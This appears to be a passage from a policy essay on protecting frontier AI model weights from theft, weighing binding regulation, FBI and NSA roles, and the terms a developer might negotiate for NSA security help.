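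Only binding rules can make a developer improve its security if it would rather spend the money elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but "adequate" is open to interpretation. RAND's security levels could make such a rule more specific. For example, regulators could require defenses against insiders above a certain level of capability, then have independent testers try to steal a decoy model. A checklist alone could quickly become outdated, and strict rules might be hard on small companies. Rules also can't provide current intelligence, such as which engineer a spy has just contacted.

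Of these options, binding rules would do most to get the expensive engineering built, and the FBI would do most about recruitment. The NSA's main contribution would be foreign intelligence and tests that imitate a state attacker. To get that help without taking on unnecessary risk, a developer could ask for these terms:

- **Separate agreements.** Help with security, tests of new models and sales to the NSA should each have their own contract, so that leaving one doesn't end the others.
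- **Limited data.** The NSA would get technical traces of attacks but no weights or customer prompts under the security agreement. Reports on the company's weaknesses would stay with the company.
- **A way to share warnings with uncleared staff.** The NSA would provide an unclassified version whenever it could, including instructions that people can act on.
- **One group of contacts.** The June memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable." A developer should get the names of people at the NSA, FBI and Commerce Department who will handle an emergency together.
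- **A yearly outside review.** An inspector general could check how many warnings were new, how many arrived in time and whether the NSA used the company's information for anything else.

A large developer could probably negotiate most of this. An industry body could agree on standard terms with the agency for smaller developers and pass the agency's unclassified warnings on to them.
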